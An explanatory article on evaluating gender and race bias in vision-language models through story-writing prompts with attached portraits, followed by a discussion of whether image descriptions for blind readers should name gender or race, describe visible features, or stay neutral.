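Many recent models decline to guess a person's job or character from a photograph. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tried 300 prompts from each of four existing bias tests. GPT-5 declined 49% to 97% of them, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 81% to 100%. Declining is reasonable for questions such as whether somebody is a CEO or a secretary, but it leaves too few answers to measure bias.

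Asking for a caption avoids refusals, but if photographs of women include more kitchen utensils, the captions will differ even when the model treats women and men alike. The researchers therefore used portraits with little background and gave the model a task unrelated to the picture. They attached a portrait with the note "I've attached my photo" and asked, for example, for a story about an imaginary person. An unbiased model should give the character a given occupation as often for male users as for female users.

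None of the 20 models refused, and all showed differences. Characters were more often mechanics when the portrait showed a man and nurses when it showed a woman. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race. The open model InternVL3.5-14B had the highest gender score, 48.0. The four proprietary models averaged 19.0 across gender and race, and the 16 open models averaged 29.3. The researchers suggest continuous monitoring after release as one possible reason for the gap but did not test this.

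The scores cannot fall below 0, so chance differences between stories raise them, and even an unbiased model would probably score above 0. The newest proprietary model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, and later models may behave differently. The story scores had almost no correlation with the scores for explaining technical terms or answering exam questions, so they may not predict bias in captions. But they do show that a face alone can change what a model writes, even with no laptop or kitchen in the background.

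### Naming gender or race, describing features, or staying neutral

Blind readers often want to know who is in a picture. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, studied the preferences of 28 blind and low-vision people. According to Xie and colleagues' summary, participants commonly wanted to know a person's gender on many kinds of website, while hair colour mattered on dating sites. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which blind people also wanted race mentioned in some contexts. Such details can help them follow the news or join a conversation about a photograph.

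A model can only judge appearance, so calling someone "woman" or "Asian" may contradict how the person described identifies. A blind reader can't easily notice the mistake and may repeat it. Most of the objections in these studies come from researchers rather than from the people in the photographs. Wang and colleagues recommend involving people whom captions have harmed, or could harm, in deciding what to measure.

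Describing visible features, such as short grey hair and glasses, avoids assigning an identity and still gives the reader something to picture. But it makes captions longer and gives the model more chances to invent a garment. It can also become an indirect way of naming a group if the model mentions skin colour only for some people.

Describing everyone with a neutral word such as "person" avoids wrong guesses but withholds information that many blind readers want. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators not to label gender or race, which would reduce guessing in the training captions but would also leave models with few examples to learn from when readers want these details. Applying any rule unevenly also causes harm. COCO's annotators rarely mentioned that someone was white, and 27% of the captions that did also mentioned a person of another race, a pattern that treats white as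 the default.

A system could start with a neutral description and add details when the reader asks. Users of Be My AI already ask follow-up questions, which appeared in 15 of the 28 descriptions that Xie and colleagues collected from social media. The answers still come from the same model, so they need the same caution. People who post photographs of themselves can avoid the problem by writing their own descriptions. MacLeod and colleagues cite a study in which blind Facebook users found descriptions most useful when the person who posted the picture wrote them, but most images online have no such description.
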